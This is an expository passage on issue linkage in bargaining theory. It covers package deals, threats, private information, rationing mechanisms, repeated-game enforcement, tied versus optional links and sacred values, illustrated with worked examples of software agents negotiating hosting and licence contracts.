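Fatima and colleagues prove that, in their model, the package deal is the best of the three procedures for both agents and the only one that always gives a Pareto-efficient result. They extend both findings to agents that do not know each other's utility functions, although the package deal may then take more computation. No pie in the model has negative value for either agent, so the agents would agree on each one separately. Separate talks therefore waste value but do not cause deadlock. Deadlock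 arises when an issue is a net loss for one side, as in the example of the two departments.

In the model of Horstmann and colleagues, however, a party can have a reason to resist the package. Suppose two countries divide two surpluses of equal size, and each values its favourite at 3 and the other at 1. If they bargain over both together, each takes its favourite and scores 3. If they hold separate talks at the same time, each takes half of both and scores 2. But if they settle the first country's favourite before they start on the second, the first country scores 3.5 and the second only 1.5. The second country concedes early because holding out would also delay talks on its own favourite. Once the first country has its favourite, it can wait, so it claims half of the other surplus too. Fatima and colleagues do not find this advantage because they solve each stage of a sequence on its own,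 so a delay on one issue puts no pressure on a party that cares about the next.

When agreements take effect matters as much as the order in which they are reached. Horstmann and colleagues cite Fershtman's result that if neither agreement takes effect until both are complete, the outcome is the same as in linked bargaining, unless the surpluses differ greatly in size. Apart from that case, two agents can discuss issues in turn and still get the linked outcome, as long as every settlement stays provisional until the last one.

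A party may also refuse a package because separate talks let it avoid an issue on which it can only lose. Suppose the first country values the first surplus at 2 and the second at 1, while the second country values them at 1 and 2. Creating the second surplus would cost the first country 1.5, and creating the first would cost the second country 0.2. In separate talks, the first country drops the second issue and gets 0.8 from the first, while the second country gets 0.4. In linked talks, the first country gets 0.7 and the second gets 1.4. Linkage raises their combined gain from 1.2 to 2.1 but leaves the first country worse off. This problem does not arise in the hosting talks, because neither party can get anything from the price alone.

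### Linkage by threat

A party can also use a second issue to make refusal worse for the other side, instead of offering it something it wants. Suppose the hosting firm already runs the buyer's email, and its agent threatens to cut off the email unless the buyer signs a one-year hosting contract at 105. Losing the email would cost the buyer 20. Refusing would therefore cost the buyer 110 in total, including the 90 that a rival charges for hosting. The seller's minimum is still 100, so there is now a zone of agreement from 100 to 110.

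The buyer's agent is right to accept 105, because refusing would cost its principal 5 more. Yet the buyer pays 15 more than if the seller had never made the threat, while the seller gains 5. The joint surplus is +10 measured from the new no-deal outcomes, but still −10 measured from the original ones. This deal and the two-year contract at 78 would count equally as successful negotiations.

Stein defined linkage as making one's conduct on one issue depend on the other side's behaviour on another, and separated coerced and threat-induced linkage from mutual linkage. Linkage is mutual when independent decisions would leave both parties worse off than another available outcome would. A threat works only if the other side believes it. If cutting off the email would cost the hosting firm 6 in lost fees, its agent would rather sell hosting for 94 than carry out the threat, so the zone widens to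 94–110 but the threat is less believable. Stein also notes that credibility depends on whether the action is reversible, as cutting off a service is and killing a hostage is not.

A weaker fallback also affects how the parties divide the gains. Leroux and Marrouch (2011), in *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points*, studied two parties that divide two surpluses of size 1. If they fail to agree on both, each falls back on its no-deal payoffs for both issues. Leroux and Marrouch start from two conditions on how a fair rule should behave. If the parties' relative strength, meaning the ratio of their no-deal payoffs, is the same on both issues, the shares should follow that ratio. A party's total should also stay the same if it shifts bargaining strength from one issue to the other. The conditions together imply that a party whose no-deal payoffs add up to *D*₁, against *D*₂ for the other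 side, receives in total

$$\frac{2D_1}{D_1+D_2}.$$

If both parties' no-deal totals are 0.5, each gets 1. If one party can reduce the other's total to 0.3, the weakened party's share falls to 0.75 and the stronger party's rises to 1.25. The Nash bargaining solution, the best-known alternative, gives both parties an equal gain over their no-deal payoffs here, so the shares would be 0.9 and 1.1. Under either rule, a party gains by damaging the other's fallback. Leroux and Marrouch derived their formula from conditions on the result and did not model threats, so it cannot be used to tell whether a threat would be credible. The formula also assumes that the parties could already agree on each issue, so it describes how they divide a surplus, not how they rescue a deadlocked negotiation.

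Musgrave argues that scholars have paid too much attention to linkage that benefits both sides equally, and that it is more important to explain how one state can force another into an unequal deal. The main example is the 1969–1972 dispute in which President Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger succeeded by linking textiles to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that the United States had occupied. They had similar leverage over Taiwan and South Korea, whose textiles were a similar threat, but refused to use it.

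Whether the linkage hurt Japan depends on what would have happened without it. In Musgrave's formal model, existing policies stay in place if talks fail, so no player can end up worse off than before. If the United States would otherwise have kept control of Okinawa, the linkage offered Japan something it wanted in return for a concession. But if Japan would have recovered Okinawa anyway, the linkage worsened its no-deal outcome, just as the threat to cut off the buyer's email worsened the buyer's.

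The choice of baseline also matters for software agents. An agent that compares each offer with its current no-deal outcome will give in to every credible threat, and other agents may learn to threaten it. A principal could instead instruct its agent to use the no-deal outcome from before the threat. The buyer's agent would then refuse to pay more than 90, which removes the reward for threatening it. But if the hosting firm carried out its threat anyway, the buyer would lose its email and be 20 worse off.

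## Does linkage help when the obstacle is private information or distrust?

The two-year contract ended the deadlock in the hosting talks by raising the joint surplus above zero. A larger surplus helps less when talks fail because the limits are private. In its last offer, the seller's agent asked for 125 from a buyer whose limit was equally likely to be anything from 90 to 150, so the offer had only a five in twelve chance of success.

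Suppose this agent can offer the two-year contract instead, and both sides know the value of the extra year. The seller's minimum falls to 75 a year and the buyer's limit now lies between 82 and 142, so some price suits both parties in every case. The seller's expected gain from asking *p* is (*p* − 75)(142 − *p*)/60, which is largest at 108.5. The buyer accepts that price 56% of the time, up from 42% without the new issue. The other 44% of talks fail although a deal was possible, compared with 42% before. For example, a buyer with a one-year limit of 110 would pay up to 102 a year for two years, and so refuses 108.5. The added issue increases the surplus, but the seller still has the same reason to ask for too much.

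### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can ensure that a buyer and a seller of a single object make every trade that would benefit both. The result assumes that each party knows what the object is worth to itself but sees the other's value as a random draw from a range, and that the two ranges overlap. It also assumes that each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away, and that no outsider contributes money.

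To cover every bargaining procedure, the proof only needs to consider programs that give both parties a reason to be honest. For any bargaining game, a neutral program could ask both parties for their values in confidence, work out how they would have played the game, and carry out the result. Neither party would gain by lying to this program, because a party that gained by lying could also have gained by playing the original game differently.

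One way to get honest reports is to charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither can improve its own price by misreporting. Each party then receives the whole gain from the trade, so the program needs outside money equal to that gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that when both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, efficient trade needs an outside subsidy of at least 1/6, which is also the average gain from efficient trade.

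Without a subsidy, the best the two can do in this case is a simple game that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied. Both name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. They therefore trade only if

$$\tfrac{2}{3}v+\tfrac{1}{12}\;\ge\;\tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v-c\;\ge\;\tfrac14.$$

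A seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers 0.42, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. Half of the time, the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, but trade happens with a probability of (3/4)²/2 = 9/32, or 28%. Since the missed trades are the ones with the smallest gains, the parties still collect 84% of the gains from efficient trade.

The theorem does not hold for every set of possible values. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem also requires both parties to have private information. If the buyer in the hosting talks knew that the seller's floor was 100, its agent could offer 100, and no possible deal would be lost. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that money is worth the same to a party however much it has,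 and finds that efficient trade is then possible if the parties' utilities do not respond too strongly to what they privately know.

### Rationing what each party can claim

Jackson and Sonnenschein showed in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005; published in *Econometrica*, 2007) that the losses from private information almost disappear when the same parties settle many similar matters together. Their method limits how often a party can claim to be reluctant.

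*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2004), a longer draft, gives an example in which an item is worth 0 or 8 to the seller and 10 or 2 to the buyer, with equal probability. The ideal rule is to trade whenever the buyer values the item more, at a price halfway between the two values. With only one item, a seller who values it at 0 will not report this honestly. An honest report leads to a price of 5 or 1, an average of 3. If the seller claims to value the item at 8, only a buyer who values it at 10 will buy, but the price is 9, so the seller receives 4.5 on average.

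Now suppose the parties bargain over 100 such items. Each gives a neutral program a list marking every item "keen" (worth 0 to the seller, or 10 to the buyer) or "reluctant" (worth 8 to the seller, or 2 to the buyer). The program accepts only lists with exactly 50 marks of each kind, because each value should turn up about half the time. It then applies the ideal rule to every item as if the marks were true.

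Under the quota, the seller can mark a 0 item as reluctant only if it marks an 8 item as keen. With one item of each kind, honest marks earn the seller 3 on the 0 item and 0.5 on the 8 item, for a total of 3.5. If it swaps the marks, it earns 4.5 on the 0 item but loses 5 on the 8 item, for a total of −0.5. Without the quota, it would mark both as reluctant and earn 5.

The same argument applies to many other decisions. The buyer's marks are half keen and half reluctant wherever the seller puts its own, so a swap by the seller doesn't affect the buyer on average. If the seller could gain from a swap, some other rule would be better for the seller than the ideal rule and no worse for the buyer. The ideal rule is Pareto-efficient on average, so no such rule exists and the seller cannot gain from a swap.

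The quota forces some false marks. For example, a seller who values 53 items at 0 must mark three of them as reluctant. When the values are equally likely, as they are here, the averages are as follows.

| Items linked | Items a party must mark falsely, on average | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

The number of false marks grows only with the square root of the number of items, so their share shrinks towards zero, and the loss from private information shrinks with it. In *A note on linked bargaining*, Cohn (2010) refined the rule for bargaining so that the loss falls exponentially. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found that one bound in the definition of "approximately truthful" was too tight, but that the theorem holds once the bound is loosened.

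The method requires each party's values to be independent from one item to the next and of the other party's values, and to add up across items. Someone must also know how often each value occurs and enforce the quota. A party that has bad luck on most of its items may want to leave. Jackson and Sonnenschein let it withdraw, but only from all the items at once, and withdrawals become rare as the number of items grows. The items need not come up at the same time. Two agents that trade server capacity every day could each have a quota of days on which they may claim to be reluctant, as long as their principals care enough about later days.

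Rationing does little for bargaining when only one issue is added. In the example, the ideal rule would produce an average surplus of 3.5 per item, and the best separate bargaining produces 3.33. Rationing two items produces less than that, at most 3.31 even if the program places the forced marks as favourably as possible and both parties must accept the result. If a party that expects to lose can withdraw, it produces at most 3.0. In the 2004 draft, Jackson and Sonnenschein wrote that rationing is an improvement even with two items, but they were comparing it with a simpler separate scheme that yields 3.13.

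Two issues do help in another of their examples, where the parties vote and cannot pay each other. Two people must settle two yes-or-no questions, and each feels either strongly or weakly about each question. When they disagree, the vote is tied and a coin decides. If only one of them feels strongly, the coin goes against that person half the time. Asking how strongly they feel about a single question is useless, because everyone will claim to feel strongly. With two questions, requiring each person to name exactly one as more important cuts the rate of such errors from one in two to one in four.

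### Offering a choice of packages

Most negotiations have no neutral program to enforce a quota. But Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016) showed in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* that ordinary offers and counter-offers can be enough if the parties know the total surplus and can make offers on packages.

In their example, Alice has four rugs, two worth 0 to her and two worth 8. Bob values two of them at 2 and two at 10. Both know that every combination of values occurs exactly once, but neither knows how much the other values any particular rug. Alice should sell Bob every rug except the one worth 8 to her and 2 to him, for a total surplus of 14.

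If Alice has to price each rug separately, she has a reason to hold out. She would have to price both of the rugs she values at 0 at 2 or less to be sure of selling them immediately. She does better by asking more, first selling the rug that Bob values at 10 and coming back to the other later. Jackson and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of such talks is inefficient.

With packages, Alice can offer both of the rugs she values at 0 plus either one of the two she values at 8, for 15 in total. If Bob picks the one he values at 10, the package is worth 22 to him and he gains 7. If he picks the other, the package is worth 14 and he loses 1, so he picks the right package. Alice gains 7 either way, so she doesn't need to know which rug he values more. If they alternate offers, whoever goes first would ask for somewhat more than half of the surplus, but they would still trade the right three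 rugs at once.

An agent that knows the total surplus should decide how much of it to claim, price every package to yield that amount, and let the other side choose one. A program can do this easily when there are few issues, but the number of possible packages grows quickly, from seven with three issues to 1,023 with ten.

Adding a single issue can be enough if each party is known to value exactly one of the two highly. Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2018), in *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal*, give an example with two goods. The seller values one at 0 and the other at 8, while the buyer values one at 2 and the other at 10. The seller does not know which good the buyer prefers, but can offer the good it values at 0 for 5, or both goods for 12. A buyer who values the first good at 10 buys it alone and gains 5. A buyer who values it at 2 can do no better than to buy both and break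 even. In both cases, the buyer gets exactly the goods it values more than the seller does, even though the parties do not know in advance whether the total surplus will be 10 or 4.

Even without such knowledge, a package can succeed where separate offers fail, because the sum of two unknown costs is easier to predict than either cost alone. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) gives the example of a buyer who values each item at 0.5, knows only that the seller's costs lie between 0 and 1, and has one chance to make offers. The buyer's best offer is 0.25 for one item and 0.67 for two. A seller whose items cost 0.3 each refuses both single offers but accepts the offer for the pair.

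Linking many goods can also change who gets the surplus. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) compares joint and separate talks over a large number of goods when the seller makes all the offers. It finds that the total surplus per good approaches the same level in both, but the buyer's gain per good falls to zero in joint talks. This happens because the seller can closely predict the buyer's average value for a large bundle and price the bundle just below it. A buyer's agent in that position would do better to insist on separate talks.

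### Experiments on deals with several parts

Two teams tested these predictions in laboratory experiments. In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) combined theory with experiments in which the parties knew the maximum surplus but not which bundle would produce it. They conclude that efficient trade is possible despite the private information, as long as the rules allow sufficiently rich offers.

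Bochet and colleagues ran the other test, with 930 participants at the University of Valencia. A buyer and a seller bargained by computer over three items. The buyer's value and the seller's cost for each item were random whole numbers from 0 to 33, so on average half of the items were worth trading. Participants could make, accept or cancel price offers at any time, but could not chat. After the first minute, the talks had a 4% chance of breaking down every ten seconds. The six main versions of the experiment differed in whether participants could make offers on bundles and in how much they knew. Some participants knew only their own values, some also knew the total surplus, and some knew everything.

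The results largely matched the theory. When participants could offer bundles, knowing just the total surplus led to nearly the same outcomes as knowing everything. When they had to bargain item by item, knowing the total was hardly better than knowing nothing about the other side, and it led to fewer agreements. Bundles helped only when participants had time to bargain. Allowing them made no difference when one side made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

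More information raised the agreement rate when the surplus was small, which is where the theory of private information predicts failures, but lowered it when the surplus was large. The rate fell because participants who could see how much was at stake took more risks by holding out and disagreed about what was fair. In a separate task, 56% of participants would accept nothing less than an equal split. Software agents have no sense of fairness unless their designers or training data give them one, so this cause of failure may only partly apply to them.

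Participants usually made offers on single items before bundles, and their first offers on bundles were more aggressive. Bochet and colleagues advise against this habit of settling the easy items first. Most often, each side moved halfway towards the other's last demand, as buyers and sellers do on eBay.

Participants in the experiment knew the exact total surplus, but real agents seldom do. An agent can estimate it from past deals if the negotiation covers many independent issues, because the errors tend to cancel out. With only one old issue and one new one, the estimate will often be poor.

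### A second issue as a guarantee

Distrust can also block a deal. The company that doubted the hosting firm's reliability would pay at most 82.5 for a service worth 110 to it, but the firm needed 100.

Suppose the firm's agent adds a second issue, a guarantee that pays the company 110 if the service fails. The company now gets 110 whether or not the service works, so it will pay up to that amount. The firm knows that its service is sound and expects to pay nothing under the guarantee, so its minimum is still 100, and the two can agree on 105. A firm that knew its service would fail would lose money on these terms, so the offer is evidence of quality. The guarantee works only if a court or another neutral party can establish whether the service failed.

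### Pooled enforcement in repeated dealings

When no outsider can enforce a promise, the threat of losing future business may enforce it. Suppose the hosting firm also runs the company's email, and the two deal with each other every month. Keeping proper backups earns the firm 1 a month, while skipping them would bring a one-time gain of 3 on top. Running the email well earns it 4 a month, while cutting corners would bring a one-time gain of 2 on top. If the company discovers a breach, it stops buying that service for good.

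The discount factor δ is what a gain of 1 next month is worth today. It is below 1 because the firm is impatient or because the relationship may end. A gain of *g* in every later month is worth *g*δ/(1 − δ) now, and the firm keeps its promise if this is at least as large as the temptation.

If the two services are tied, a breach on either one ends both. A firm that cheats would therefore cheat on both at once, gaining 5 once and then losing 5 a month.

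| Discount factor | Backups alone (temptation 3) | Email alone (temptation 2) | Both tied (temptation 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67, fails | 2.67, holds | 3.33, fails |
| 0.6 | 1.5, fails | 6, holds | 7.5, holds |
| 0.8 | 4, holds | 16, holds | 20, holds |

At a discount factor of 0.6, a company that understands the firm's incentives will not pay for backups under a separate contract. The email business is worth 4 more to the firm than is needed to prevent cheating, which more than covers the shortfall of 1.5 on backups. Tying the services together makes both promises believable without changing either service.

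At a discount factor of 0.4, the spare value on email is only 0.67, too little to cover the 2.33 shortfall on backups. A tied link, which requires the parties to settle both services or neither, therefore fails, and they lose an email contract that would have worked. Under an optional link, they can still sign the email contract alone. In this example, tying helps only when the discount factor is at least 0.5 and below 0.75.

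Bernheim and Whinston analyzed this pooling of incentives in 1990 for firms that compete in several markets. They found that it gives no advantage when the firms and markets are identical, because no market has spare enforcement power. Two copies of the backup contract would also fail together at 0.6, because the 3 at stake is less than the temptation of 6. Folmer and co-authors applied the idea in 1993 to environmental agreements between governments. The calculations above assume that the gains on the two issues are independent, but Spagnolo and Limão relaxed that assumption by studying issues that are substitutes.

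Pooling also requires that the same parties meet again and recognise each other. An automated agent whose principal can return under a new name has little to lose from a breach.

### Accidental breaches

A faulty disk can make a backup fail, and the company may be unable to tell this from cheating. If the services are tied, the failure ends the email contract as well. The alternative is ringfencing, which means punishing a breach only on the issue where it occurred.

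Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, so each promise holds on its own, and backups fail by accident in one month out of twenty. With separate punishments, the backup contract is worth 4.2 to the firm over its expected life and the email contract is worth 20. If the services are tied, the contracts are worth 20.8 together, because each accident ends both. The firm loses about 14% of the relationship's value, and tying the services prevents no additional cheating.

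At 0.6, the choice is closer because the backup promise holds only when it is tied to the email contract. With an accident in one month out of ten, the tied pair is worth 10.9, compared with 10 for email alone. If accidents happen in more than one month out of six, the tied pair fails because the future of the relationship is no longer worth enough to stop the firm from cheating on both services.

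The parties can also put only part of the email business at stake. At 0.6 and without accidents, a quarter is enough, because the firm would lose 1.5 on backups and 1.5 on email, which together match the temptation of 3. With accidents, the parties must put a larger share at stake.

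## When does linkage shrink the set of possible agreements?

At a discount factor of 0.4, tying the email contract to the backup contract prevented an email deal that would have worked alone. Linkage can also prevent workable deals when every promise is reliable.

Suppose a software firm needs at least 80 for a licence and a buyer will pay up to 90. Any price in between suits both, and the joint surplus is 10. The seller's agent then adds a data-sharing clause that would let the seller use the buyer's records to improve its product. The clause is worth 15 to the seller but would cost the buyer 30. With the clause, the seller would accept as little as 65, but the buyer would pay no more than 60. The joint surplus is now 10 + 15 − 30 = −5, so no price suits both.

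### Optional and tied links

If the link is optional, the agents can drop the clause and sign the licence at 85, but if it is tied, they lose a licence that both wanted. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2001) makes the same distinction for treaties. There, "linkage" means that agreements can cover several issues, and "tie-in" means that they must, so no issue can be settled alone.

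Between two parties, linkage can shrink the set of possible agreements only if the link is tied. A tied link replaces the earlier deals with a different set, which may be larger, smaller or empty. An optional link keeps every earlier deal available and adds new ones.

An agent can tie two issues together by accident. Bargaining over whole packages does no harm as long as an offer can omit the data-sharing clause. But if the programmer lists only "monthly summaries" and "full records" as possible values for the clause, every package contains some data sharing, and the agents can no longer agree on a licence without it. To avoid this, each new issue needs a value that means "leave things as they are".

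A seller may also tie on purpose, hoping to get the clause from buyers who don't much mind it. Suppose the clause would cost half of all buyers 30 and the other half only 5, and the seller cannot tell them apart. If it ties the clause to the licence, its best price is 85, which only the second group will pay. It gains 85 + 15 − 80 = 20 from each of those buyers, or 10 per buyer overall. Selling the plain licence to everyone at 90 also yields 10 per buyer. If the seller instead offers both versions and lets the buyer choose, it loses no sales and gains 10 from each buyer in the first group and 20 from each in the second, a higher average of 15.

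### A new issue that loses value

A tied issue that costs one side more than it benefits the other narrows the zone of agreement by the difference. If the data clause is always worth 15 to the seller, the zone narrows only when the clause costs the buyer more than 15.

| Cost of the clause to the buyer | Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Width of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no clause) | 80 | 90 | 10 |
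| 10 | 65 | 80 | 15 |
| 15 | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| 20 | 65 | 70 | 5 |
| 30 | 65 | 60 | No zone |

At a cost of 15, the zone is as wide as it was without the clause, but it has moved from 80–90 down to 65–75. An agent that keeps a separate price floor of 80 will therefore deadlock, even though a deal is still possible.

The obvious remedy is to remove the data clause, which makes the licence deal possible again. Sebenius points out that subtracting an issue can have the same range of effects as adding one, including one-sided gains from the use of power. Removing contract length from the hosting talks, for example, would prevent a deal, because only the two-year term made one possible.

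Power over the agenda is easiest to see when the price is already fixed. Suppose the parties have settled on 85 for the licence, and the draft contract also includes a penalty for late support. The penalty is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 4, so the buyer gains 17 from the contract and the seller gains 1. If the seller's agent gets the penalty removed from the agenda, each party gains 5, which leaves the seller 4 better off but the pair 8 worse off. An agent should therefore check who benefits when its opponent proposes to simplify the talks by dropping an issue.

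Diplomats subtract issues from negotiations often enough for researchers to record it. In *To Link or Not to Link?*, McKibben used archived webcasts of the United Nations climate talks to code both the addition and the subtraction of issues.

Sometimes the parties cannot drop the clause, for example because the seller's principal insists on it in every contract. A third issue can then make up the loss. Suppose a named support engineer is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 4. The seller's minimum becomes 69 and the buyer's maximum 72, so a deal is possible again, with a joint surplus of 3. Without the data clause, the licence and the engineer together would have had a surplus of 18. Adding a third issue is therefore worse than removing the bad one, and the agent also has to spend time looking for it.

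### Losses that fall on the same party

Linkage can eliminate a possible agreement even when it increases the joint surplus. Suppose the sales and design departments have agreed to share a project calendar, which is worth 3 to sales and 1 to design. The sales agent then insists on linking the calendar to rushed quotations, which are worth 5 to sales and −2 to design. The package is worth 8 to sales and −1 to design, so its joint surplus is 7, compared with 4 for the calendar alone. Design refuses the package because it is worse for design than no deal, and the departments cannot pay each other to make up the difference.

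The package would be acceptable to both departments if sales could make design a transfer worth between 1 and 8. They could also agree to only part of the new issue, since design still gains if it rushes fewer than half of the quotations. Or they could add a third issue on which design gains, such as the fuller customer data, which costs sales 3 and is worth 6 to design. Each department would then gain 5 from the three issues together.

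Political scientists have studied this problem with spatial models, like the one Musgrave used, which replace payoffs with positions and measure an outcome by its distance from each party's preferred point. In 1990, Morgan developed a theory of linkage in international crises from a spatial model that combines the spatial theory of voting with utility-based bargaining theory. Morgan argued that existing explanations of why linkage fails were inadequate, and looked for the characteristics of issues and disputants that make success likely.

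Musgrave's example can illustrate why both kinds of characteristic matter. Congress, which wants 1 on both issues, and the foreign government, which wants 0, both accepted a package of 0.5 and 0.5 because each had the advantage on one issue. If existing policies were instead 0.75 on both issues, Congress would have the advantage on both. The same package would then bring the foreign government closer to its goal, from a distance of 1.06 to 0.71, but move Congress further from its own, from 0.35 to 0.71. No other package would work. The existing policies lie on the straight line between the two preferred points, so any package that brings one party closer to its goal takes the other further away.

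The result changes if the parties care most about different issues. Suppose Congress gives the second issue four times the weight of the first when it adds up squared distances, and the foreign government does the reverse. Moving from 0.75 on both issues to 0.6 on the first and 0.85 on the second then reduces the distance for both parties, from 0.56 to 0.50 for Congress and from 1.68 to 1.47 for the foreign government.

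Tying a second demand to an agreement can also block it in this setting. Suppose policy is at 1.2 on the first issue, which is further than even Congress wants, and at 0.5 on the second. With equal weights, both parties would accept a move to 0.9 on the first issue alone. If Congress insists that the second issue move to 1 in the same vote, the foreign government's distance from its ideal point rises from 1.30 to 1.35, so it vetoes the package and Congress loses the change it wanted on the first issue. The foreign government would have accepted the package if it had set the second issue at 0.9.

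### Holding a settled issue hostage

Parties often agree that no issue is final until all of them are. This lets them trade between issues, but it also lets one stalled issue block all the others.

In the earlier hosting example, a buyer's limit of 110 would give hosting a joint surplus of 10. Suppose the agents have already settled the terms of the staff training contract, which has a joint surplus of 17. If they sign it at once and have a 40% chance of agreeing on hosting, their expected joint gain is 17 + 0.4 × 10 = 21. If they delay signing until they agree on hosting, they will get either 27 or nothing. Waiting is better for the pair only if the added pressure raises the chance of a hosting deal above 21/27, or about 78%.

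The party with less to lose on a settled issue may still gain by holding it back. Suppose the training contract gives the buyer 14 and the seller 3, and a separate hosting deal would be priced at 105. If the seller signs the training contract now, it can expect 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. If its agent instead holds the contract back and demands 110 for hosting, and this succeeds half the time, the seller's expected gain rises to 0.5 × (3 + 10) = 6.5, while the buyer's falls from 16 to 7.

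The agents can limit the damage by making the link temporary. They can keep every settlement provisional while they look for trades, and agree that whatever they have settled by a certain date will take effect even if other issues remain open. They have to agree to this before either side knows which issue will stall, because afterwards the party that benefits from the delay will refuse.

### Gains that overlap

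The calculations so far assume that a package is worth the sum of its parts. Two issues are substitutes if a gain on one makes a gain on the other worth less. A buyer might value extra storage at 12 and an off-site copy of its files at 10, but the two together at only 14, because both protect it against losing data. Each costs the seller 8 to provide. Storage alone has a joint surplus of 4 and the copy alone has 2, but the two together have 14 − 16 = −2.

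An agent that scores packages with a weighted sum will expect a surplus of 22 − 16 = 6 and propose the pair. If the seller offers the services only as a bundle, the parties get neither. If the link is optional, they can still settle on storage. This failure is easy to miss because each issue looks good when the agent checks it separately.

Linking substitutes has the opposite effect on enforcement. Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, studied governments that must enforce their own agreements by threatening to stop cooperating. Linking substitutes makes those threats stronger. According to the abstract, the reverse is true for complements, where a gain on one issue makes a gain on the other worth more.

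Suppose a supplier has two contracts, each paying 2 a month. If it cheats on a contract, that contract pays 3 that month and nothing afterwards. A supplier that treats the gains as substitutes might value monthly totals of 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6 at 0, 5, 8, 9 and 9.5 respectively. A supplier that treats them as complements might value the same totals at 0, 2, 6, 9 and 13. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which each supplier keeps its promises.

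| How the supplier values the two gains | Separate contracts | Tied contracts | Separate contracts, each under its own manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values simply add up | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Substitutes | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Complements | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

With substitutes, a supplier that cheats on one of two separate contracts gains 1 once and loses 3 a month. If the contracts are tied, it will cheat on both or neither. If it cheats on both, it gains only 1.5, because the second illicit payment adds little, and loses 8 a month. It therefore keeps its promises at a lower discount factor than it would under separate contracts.

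With complements, the supplier is most tempted to cheat on both contracts at once, which brings 7 immediately and costs 6 a month. It can do this whether or not the contracts are tied, so tying them changes nothing. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) makes this point and so narrows the claim in the 1999 abstract. Putting each contract under an independent manager does help, because neither manager can then arrange to cheat on both. Linkage does harm only if it prevents this delegation and neither issue has much spare enforcement power that could help enforce the other. If the managers stay independent while a breach still ends both contracts, the threshold for complements falls further, to 0.33.

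A principal that uses a separate software agent for each issue already has such managers, as long as the agents cannot coordinate. Merging them into one agent to trade across issues would give up that protection.

Even a link that strengthens a relationship overall can weaken the terms on one issue. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) models two identical countries that cooperate on import tariffs and on taxes on polluting production. Without linkage, a country that raises its tariffs faces retaliation only in tariffs, but with linkage it can face retaliation in both policies. Limão proved that any combination of policies the countries can sustain without linkage is also sustainable with it, because a country could always cheat on both policies at once and linkage only makes the punishment harsher. This result doesn't contradict the failure at a discount factor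 of 0.4, because Limão's countries can choose the level of cooperation separately for each policy, including none, while the company that tied email to backups could not.

Countries can use the extra enforcement from linkage to cooperate more on pollution while cooperating less on trade. Suppose the two policies don't affect each other's value and tariffs are easier to enforce, so that the countries could just sustain free trade. Allowing a small tariff barely reduces their welfare, because small changes near the best policy have negligible effects. But it also reduces the temptation to cheat, which lets them raise pollution taxes, where the gains are larger. The countries are better off overall, but consumers of imported goods pay more because both tariffs and pollution taxes rise. Limão notes that these consumers may block the linkage if nobody compensates them.

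The countries avoid this trade-off and can increase both kinds of cooperation if lower tariffs make higher pollution taxes less valuable. Limão calls such tariffs and taxes "strategic complements", but the gains from cooperating on them are substitutes, so the result agrees with Spagnolo's. In Limão's trade model, both kinds of cooperation can increase only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and lobbies for industries competing with imports are not too powerful.

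An agent whose principal cares mainly about the original issue should therefore consider more than a deal's total value. It can protect that issue by setting a minimum for it before the link takes effect.

### An offer that causes offence

The rule that an optional link cannot remove a deal assumes that making an offer doesn't change what the other side wants, which is false for some issues. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Palestinian and Israeli participants on issues they considered sacred. Offering material incentives to compromise increased violent opposition to the compromise. Opposition fell when the adversary made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

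Researchers call values of this kind protected or sacred, because people refuse to trade them for money. Adding money to a package normally makes it more attractive to the party that receives the money, but when a protected value is at stake it can make the package less attractive, because the offer implies that the value is for sale. *What Sustains Wars*, a more recent discussion of the will to fight, argues that a business-like approach to negotiation as a whole would probably fail with the most committed adversaries.

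The evidence comes from violent conflicts, and commercial talks are usually calmer, but a milder version of the effect is still plausible there. Suppose the buyer of the software licence is a hospital that believes it holds its patients' records in trust. The seller's agent offers to lower the price by 15 in return for the records, and the hospital refuses. Under a standard opponent model, the refusal means the hospital puts a high weight on the records, so the agent offers 30 and then 45. By then the hospital may no longer want to buy even the plain licence, although the agent never withdrew that option.

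Since the loss comes from the offer itself, making the link optional does not prevent it. The agent can instead drop the issue as soon as the other side rejects money on principle. Some negotiators will claim a principle they don't hold to get a better price, but an agent that believes them loses only the value of the clause, while one that keeps pressing risks the whole contract.

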